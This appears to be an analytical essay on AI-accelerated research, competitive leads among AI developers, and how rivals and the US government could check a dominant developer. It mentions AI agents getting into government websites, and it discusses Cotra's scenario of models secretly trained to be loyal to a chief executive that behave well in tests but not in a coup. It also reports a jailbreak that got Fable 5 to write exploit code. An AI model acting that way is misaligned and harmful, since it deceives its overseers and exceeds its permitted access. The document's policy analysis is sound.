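The best evidence on automation comes from the companies themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026, which rates AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (fully autonomous). By August, Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at level 5.

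The share of research that is automated doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Other work has probably sped up too, but new delays have appeared. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit how fast the whole can go.

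Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite technical workers who said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an estimate from Anthropic of roughly four times. They also cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day. Self-reports are unreliable, and more code isn't the same as more progress, but all the figures suggest a gain.

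Faster research does not have to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers or chips. It would if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort
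- how much research effort rises with AI capability
- how much capability rises with better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that efficiency rises about in proportion to research inputs. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds some 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold (e-fold) gain. The feedback loop, in which more capable AI speeds up AI research, therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%.

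The index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, a 9% gain in research productivity per index point would make research a little over three times as productive in a year, and a 15% gain would make it seven times as productive. Present feedback is strong by ordinary standards but, on this estimate, still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think it is strengthening.

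The threshold could easily be wrong. One estimate the economists list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other numbers unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the current 9% would already exceed it. The threshold could also be too low. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold, each unit of input is achieving less and the threshold is higher. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

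An acceleration could also run out. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if the cost of that step fell to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could have a similar effect. *Lossy self-improvement* argues more broadly that friction and repetition grow as developers add agents and chips, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Cunningham and colleagues take such bottlenecks seriously but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

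### What faster research would do to a lead

A feedback loop that speeds up the whole field doesn't necessarily help the leader. If two developers stay the same number of months apart, the leader's advantage in capability grows only while progress is accelerating. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is therefore roughly the point at which a fixed lead in months would produce a growing lead in capability without any new researchers or chips. Diffusion counteracts this by reducing the number of months between the developers.

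Sytsma's estimate of a positive λx assumed that only the leader would have automated AI research. That assumption doesn't hold in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapidly increasing use of AI in their own research. Each can use its own models, so the leader is unlikely to have a permanently higher rate of progress.

On this evidence, a company's lead is more likely to shrink than grow if nobody interferes, at least while leading developers sell their best models and followers can raise money. That could change if one developer got much better research systems than its rivals and kept them private. Rivals couldn't distill those systems, and more of the developer's progress would come from ideas nobody else had. The developer would give up sales, but investors might cover the loss for a few years, which could be long enough for its lead to grow.

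Outsiders might not notice in time that a leader's advantage has begun to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress with how quickly further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one other. In that model, progress can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and it can also be fast without amplifying itself. A steady trend on a public index is therefore weak evidence that a leader's advantage is not yet compounding.

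## What competing companies would accept

A company that has fallen behind but expects to catch up can carry on as before. If it doubts it will catch up, it can challenge the leader in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

| Move | What it costs the rival | What limits its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Match the leader | Billions of dollars for chips and staff | The leader keeps improving in the meantime |
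| Cut prices | Money that would have paid for the next model | The leader can cut prices too |
| Back open-weight models | Sales of its own closed models | Running them still takes chips |
| Hire the leader's staff | Very high pay | New staff bring knowledge but no computing power |
| Withhold chips, cloud capacity or model access | Income from a large customer | The customer can look for another supplier |
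| Sue | Legal fees and disclosure of its own records | The leader can keep working while the case runs |
| Lobby | Rules that may later bind the rival as well | Governments have aims of their own |
| Merge or form an alliance | Some or all of its independence | Deals take months, and competition law restricts them |

### Cutting off supplies

In the clearest recent case of a company using its power as a supplier, the supplier was ahead of the company it targeted. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, announced that it would buy the start-up behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, Reuters). According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Cursor offered its users OpenAI's models, so the purchase made an OpenAI customer part of a competitor.

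On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed an end date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying any future models. It explained that Musk's companies had broken OpenAI's terms before, and that OpenAI could cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that the decision also strengthens OpenAI's own coding product, Codex. OpenAI may well have been motivated by both distrust of Musk's companies and the benefit to Codex.

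The damage to Cursor is limited. Developers can still use OpenAI's current models in Cursor through their own accounts, other companies sell models that are nearly as good, and SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. A cut-off would hurt much more if the supplier were a year ahead of everyone else.

Leading AI companies also depend on suppliers. *AI wars*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, describes Musk as selling computing power to them at a steep markup. He could presumably refuse to renew those deals, but he would lose the income. A company can also try to buy up a scarce input before its competitors do. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk in a 2017 email that exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition" (OpenAI, 2024).

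### Hiring and suing

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and Contrary Research counts 14 other researchers who eventually followed him to Anthropic. Such departures may matter less as a company gets closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. In 2017, Musk told OpenAI's other founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed in an email reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, saying they expected the company to matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. If they were right, hiring away the leader's staff works best early, while the lead still depends on what a few people know.

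Lawsuits haven't stopped a leader so far. By December 2024, by OpenAI's count, Musk had tried four times in less than a year to reframe his legal claims against the company. OpenAI replied, "You can't sue your way to AGI", and its models topped the Epoch index for much of 2025 and 2026. Musk's testimony has also hurt him. One reason OpenAI gave for cutting off Cursor was his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

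### Baker's claim and Anthropic's answers

How hard companies fight depends on how far ahead they expect the leader to get. On the *All-In* podcast, Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei had spoken of Anthropic as the last private company. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Baker attributed this to "multiple people I trust". Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* describes a version of the claim in which governments would be the only other actors left.

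Sholto Douglas, who leads technical work on Anthropic's infrastructure, called this "completely false". He cited a January essay in which Amodei treated the concentration of economic power as a danger. Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight", but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard a version of the story and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public statements. Amodei replied on 15 August without mentioning the remark. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, soon pointed out the omission. Nobody has produced a recording or a named witness, so the remark is still hearsay, and Baker has partly withdrawn it.

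Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, and argued that open-weight models only shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips. He preferred rules that slow the best models and leave followers free to catch up. His example was California's AI law SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

Such rules would make a lead easier for followers to accept because they would shorten it. Sacks doesn't believe they would work this way. According to Kahn, he thinks Anthropic uses fear to win strict regulation that only it can easily comply with. The exemption fairly answers this objection for small companies, but it doesn't help a large rival such as Meta, which would have to comply while still behind.

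Baker's story matters even if it is false, because rivals act on what they believe about a leader. In a 2016 email about Google's DeepMind, Musk wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A company that follows this rule will contest some leads that would have faded on their own.

### The escape-velocity argument

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* applies its idea of a race between a leader and its opponents to this exchange. The opponents' chances depend on their combined power and on how readily they unite, since they must first settle their own quarrels. A fast enough leader can therefore win even if its opponents were stronger at the start. The post adds Imperial Japan to Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany as powers that lost once they slowed down.

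The post lists three beliefs that would lead Anthropic to expect a different ending for an AI company:

- AI that can replace most workers would let a huge company move as fast as a start-up, so newcomers could no longer beat it by being leaner.
- AI is already speeding up its own development, and Anthropic's revenue, which rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, is an early sign of what follows.
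- AI will outperform human researchers from some time between 2027 and 2029, which could take a company from $10 billion a year to tens of trillions in under four years.

One reader adds that copies of the same AI can probably coordinate better than AIs from different companies, which would give a single large developer an advantage over an alliance of the same total size.

Revenue gives a rough test of the speed. Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in the five months to May, doubling about every two months. At that pace it would have passed $90 billion within another two months, but Kahn reports that it had reached $65 billion by August. Going from $10 billion to $20 trillion in four years takes eleven doublings, or one every 4.4 months.

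Anthropic's own forecast is for much slower growth still. Benzinga reports that the company expects $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue by 2028, about three times the August rate. That would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in the world, but it would still have to contend with its rivals and its government. The forecast may be too low, since a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to be cautious, and the escape-velocity post mentions that Amodei has talked of trillion-dollar revenue within one or two years. Still, revenue has grown very fast so far, and that growth has begun to slow.

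### Whether rivals combined against Anthropic

凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, notes that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had all recently criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly. They complained that he held too much power, was too gloomy about AI or exaggerated the dangers of open models.

The evidence that the rivals went on to act together is weaker. The escape-velocity post gives no prices, products or dates for the price war it attributes to Meta. The cheap model that alarmed Silicon Valley that summer was Kimi K3, which is Chinese. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The *AI wars* column describes large companies moving to Chinese open-weight models to save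 money and keep their data away from the big American developers. This shift could take a lot of business from Anthropic without anyone having planned it.

The coalition for open-weight models did exist. In a July letter, dozens of companies asked the American government to leave such models unrestricted. Google and OpenAI signed it, as did Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. But the signatories were writing to the government, while the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers it suspected of distillation. Most of them had ordinary reasons to sign. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to whoever runs the models.

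Amodei, like the letter, opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models. In a post on Anthropic's website, he argued that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He asked instead for measures such as tighter controls on chip sales to China.

None of the signatories is known to have refused to supply Anthropic or lowered its prices as part of the campaign. In September the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined Amodei's call to slow work at the frontier, which members of an alliance against him would be unlikely to do. The companies were lobbying together on a point they agreed on, which takes little commitment and is easy to reverse. It is weak evidence that they would unite against one company if it did gain a large lead.

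### Reasons to accept a leader

Leads on Epoch's index have been narrow, so companies probably tolerate each other's leads today mainly because they expect to catch up. A company that concluded it would never lead again would need some other reason to accept a rival's lead.

One thing competing companies would accept is a share in the leader's gains. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received commercial rights to its technology. But Willison (2026) traces the history of a clause, apparently dropped in April 2026, that would have voided those rights once AGI existed. Microsoft would have lost its share at about the time OpenAI's lead became most valuable. A rival that tolerates a leader for profit needs a contract that still binds the leader after it succeeds, but a leader that no longer needs partners has little reason to honour one.

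A rival that has no substitute for the leader's model will put up with a lot, but it may still be unhappy and will pay for a substitute as soon as it can. The *AI wars* column lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who warn that the leading AI companies want to take over their customers' businesses. After Anthropic and the American government both restricted what others could do with frontier models, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argued that the restrictions had pushed businesses and governments to look for alternatives.

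Finally, a rival that cared mainly about AI going well might stand aside for a leader whose goals it trusted, as OpenAI once promised to do.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

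A close race might never trigger the pledge. Suppose that four developers each have a 20% chance of building AGI within two years, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59%, but no single developer has reached the threshold. The pledge would apply only if one project was clearly ahead, which is also when OpenAI would have the strongest commercial reasons to keep competing. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the other project's values were good enough.

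OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause to anyone. It has competed with Anthropic as hard as with any other company, even though Anthropic presents itself as the more safety-conscious of the two. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the department (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). The deal didn't violate the clause, since nobody had shown that Anthropic was within two years of AGI, but it is hard to picture the same company handing over its researchers and chips.

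It is also unclear whether OpenAI still intends to keep its promise to step aside. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the company's restructuring, reports that the Charter survived with the clause intact. But Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out the company's current commitments without repeating the clause. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

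### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Even OpenAI's founders did not trust each other with AGI. In 2017 they were negotiating over a company to raise the money they needed, and Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to him and Sam Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that this structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but the way he negotiated had convinced them that he did.

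Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that all of them already feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and that OpenAI existed to prevent one. They also doubted Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes their question to him: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The emails came out through a lawsuit, and OpenAI published some of them to embarrass Musk. But Sutskever and Brockman wrote them in private, years before the case, and were no kinder to Altman, who still runs OpenAI, than to Musk.

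People who distrusted a likely winner have usually responded by starting a competitor. Three of today's main developers, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, exist partly because their founders would not accept someone else's lead. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, reproduces an email Altman wrote before OpenAI existed, in which he said it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build AI first. Musk said when he left OpenAI in 2018, by OpenAI's account, that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He founded xAI in 2023. According to the profile that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei had long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up in control of the most powerful AI.

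Starting a new rival has become much more expensive. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, for at most $12 million, and thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor alone. A researcher who loses faith in the leader today can still join an existing rival, but would struggle to create a new one.

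### What competition law allows

A company is free to slow or abandon its own research, but it runs into legal trouble if it agrees with a competitor to do so. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown of AI development as such an agreement. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection.

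Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies' own statements have put them in a difficult position, because competition economists look at whether an agreement cuts output before they look at its purpose. He thinks the companies should have developed safety procedures together and let slower releases follow as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is lawful.

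The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases any better than the law required. Their joint work on the cleaning technology was legal. AI companies that set a common safety standard could also break competition law if they agreed not to exceed it.

Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who fear it would strengthen the largest firms. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Other current and former officials think the law already allows real safety work. A 2014 policy statement lets competitors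 share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't cover agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them. On 18 September 2026 plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged pact to slow development, according to Hetzscholdt's *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still debated whether companies need an exemption or clearer guidance.

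Antitrust law makes it harder for rivals to act together, whether to accept a leader or to resist one. If OpenAI negotiated an agreement to stop competing with another developer, as its Charter foresees, the two companies would need a strong justification to satisfy antitrust authorities. So would rivals that jointly refused to sell chips or cloud capacity to a leader. American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, which may be one reason the only broad coalition so far produced a letter.

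Companies can also merge. SpaceX and Cursor took about four months to go from a tentative agreement in late April to a completed deal in August. That is quick enough at today's pace of progress, with the length of task that the best models can handle roughly doubling every four months. If progress were ten times faster, that length would double about ten times before a similar merger closed, so the leader's rivals would have to start combining long before they were sure they needed to.

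## What the home government would permit

A government can act much faster than an alliance of companies. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the American government at 5:21 p.m. and switched off its two newest models for every customer the same day. A developer far ahead of everyone else might be harder to control, because the government could depend on it too much to shut it down or might not know what the developer was building.

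### Whether a company could outmatch the state

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a company with a lead of a few months could end up stronger than the state it operates in. She reasons that as AI gets better at finding software flaws, committing fraud and flying armed drones, people will need AI to defend themselves against it. Today they can buy that defence from several companies of about equal ability. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a huge gap in capability, and people may have no adequate defence against the leader's AI except that AI itself.

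Police and armed forces would then rely on one company, which could exploit them by training its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, so that the government was in effect staffed by double agents. Or the company could sell nothing and use its best systems to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a small lead at the right moment would pull far ahead. That is less likely while several developers are automating their research at once, but a leader that kept its best research systems private might still do it.

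The weapons are the weakest part of the argument. However good a company's software is, it runs on chips that other firms make, in data centres that draw as much power as a city. The company's staff live under the state's laws, and it needs the courts to enforce its contracts. To build weapons, it would also need factories, materials and test sites. A president who believed a company was arming itself could cut its electricity or send police to its offices within hours.

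The home government would have to notice a developer's dominance before deciding whether to permit it. Segal points out that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, and that dramatic breakthroughs could surprise governments. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024.

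The government would also have to be able to manage without the leader's AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputes that Anthropic loses control of a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The company can't see what users ask the model, alter it, or shut it down. So a leader that fell out with the government could not switch off the military's existing copies, but it could withhold the next model, which would matter more the faster models improved.

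A hidden loyalty would be harder to deal with, because it would be inside the copy. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, but a model could behave well in every test and still act differently in a coup. Cotra's case is therefore strongest on secrecy and dependence. A company is unlikely to defeat the state by force, but it could reach a position where the state doesn't dare to use force against it.

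### Cotra's two remedies

Governments could avoid relying on a single company by keeping several equally capable. Cotra doubts that they could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race would leave each developer less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules for the companies.

One rule would require a company to sell to anyone whatever models it uses internally. A leader could then no longer keep its best models to itself, which is the most plausible way for a company's lead to start growing. It would also have to stop using any model that was too dangerous to sell. OpenAI, for example, could not have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally after abandoning its release over safety concerns. The rule would need some limit on prices, since a company could otherwise comply by charging more than anyone would pay.

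The other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. This addresses the double agents directly. A third party would have to check compliance with both rules, and it is much harder to check what a company has trained into a model than what it sells.

A reader named Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under partial nationalisation, the executive branch would control when companies release models and have a large say in the values they are trained to follow. Linch finds this worrying too, because it would concentrate power in the government.

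### Refusing to buy

Purchasing is the government's mildest instrument, but the Trump administration used it harshly in 2026. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude and to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the court's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

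Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Taken literally, his ban could have destroyed Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host its models and work for the military. The government later retreated. The Justice Department assured the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

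Two courts then ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after the two announcements of 27 February. Before the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The law it had used covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and the court found no sign that Anthropic was an adversary.

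On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic under a second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon didn't need to show hostility. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. One of the three judges dissented because she thought this law, too, requires malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

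The majority's fear is a mild form of Cotra's double agents. It depends only on the trainer of a model deciding what it will refuse to do, not on remote access. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues in the government's favor that a supplier the military can't do without shouldn't reserve control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but it doesn't justify trying to ruin the one that refused.

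The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

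The dispute also exposes a problem with training models to obey the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law wasn't written to address. A law-abiding model would carry out any surveillance that Congress hadn't yet forbidden. Cotra's rule would take power away from the company, as she intends, but much of that power would go to whichever officials interpret the law.

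Refusing to buy from a developer works only if the government can buy from another. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. Even so, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a security risk, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei about a contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of OpenAI, the ban would probably have hurt the government more than the company.

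### Audits and early access

The American government asks for little information about models before their release, and companies provide it voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to design a scheme for testing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers who take part can give the government up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to other partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

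The scheme wouldn't catch the developer Cotra worries about. The access period comes before a planned release, so it would never start for a company that didn't intend to release its model. The company could also decline to take part.

The accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is weaker still. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The administration responded by endorsing self-policing, so for now it is willing to tolerate a great deal from a leading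 developer that doesn't defy it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the June executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take a model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group of security partners. On 12 June, the department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

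The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns. The government's letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

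Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. Older and weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities when the company tested them. Every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted.

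The episode is better evidence about the government's power than about the model. The June executive order had stated that its testing scheme created no mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for exporting Fable or Mythos, which means one had been required for 18 days. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick also said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

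Anthropic complied at once. After the dispute, it promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

Release controls stop customers from using a model but don't necessarily stop its developer. The June order, as Anthropic described it, didn't forbid the company's American employees to keep working with Fable 5. A government that often held models back this way would widen the gap between what the leader uses and what everyone else can buy, a gap Cotra wants to close.

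### Antitrust, compulsory orders and takeover

In principle, courts could use antitrust law to break up a leader or make it license its technology. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission enforces consumer law as well as competition law, so the inquiry may not be about market power. Antitrust cases also take years, while developers' leads so far have mostly lasted weeks.

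A compulsory order is faster. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. He also threatened to ban the company as a security risk. The California court noted that these threats were inconsistent, since one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. Hegseth never invoked the Act against Anthropic, so the courts didn't have to decide whether it could force a developer to supply a model on terms the developer had rejected. An order might not achieve much anyway if the Pentagon wanted a differently trained model, because retraining takes skilled people who could do the job badly or leave.

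A takeover would face the same difficulty. The government would get the chips and the trained models on the first day, but it would keep the lead only if the researchers stayed, and many might not. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, against the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket.

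A government takeover would face legal and financial obstacles too. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. Görgen reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in September. That is more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

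Full nationalisation looks unlikely without an emergency that persuades Congress to support it. Linch's partial version is much more plausible, because the government tried most of it in 2026. It controlled the release of Fable 5 for 18 days and tried to use a contract to decide what Claude would do for the military, neither of which required it to own any shares.

### Two monopolies that governments tolerated

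Britain's East India Company is the closest historical case to a company that outmatches a state. It held a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia from 1600, and in the 1760s it became the effective ruler of Bengal. By a common estimate, its army had 260,000 men in 1803, twice as many as Britain's. Yet it never fought Parliament. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, its charter had to be renewed, and it relied on the Royal Navy to protect its ships.

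Parliament tightened its control over the East India Company in stages, usually when the company needed something. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy. The government lent it £1.4 million and in return imposed the Regulating Act of 1773, which made the directors show ministers their letters from India. From 1784 a government board could overrule the directors on political and military matters. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on Indian trade in 1813, under pressure from merchants who wanted a share, and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. The Crown took over the company's territory and army in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of the previous year.

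The American telephone company AT&T got a better bargain. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, it avoided an antitrust suit by giving up its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connecting independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and agreeing to limits on buying competitors. The government took control of the telephone network in 1918, during the First World War, handed it back a year later, and then tolerated a regulated monopoly for decades. A later antitrust suit ended on mild terms in 1956, after the Defense Department argued that breaking up AT&T would harm military work.

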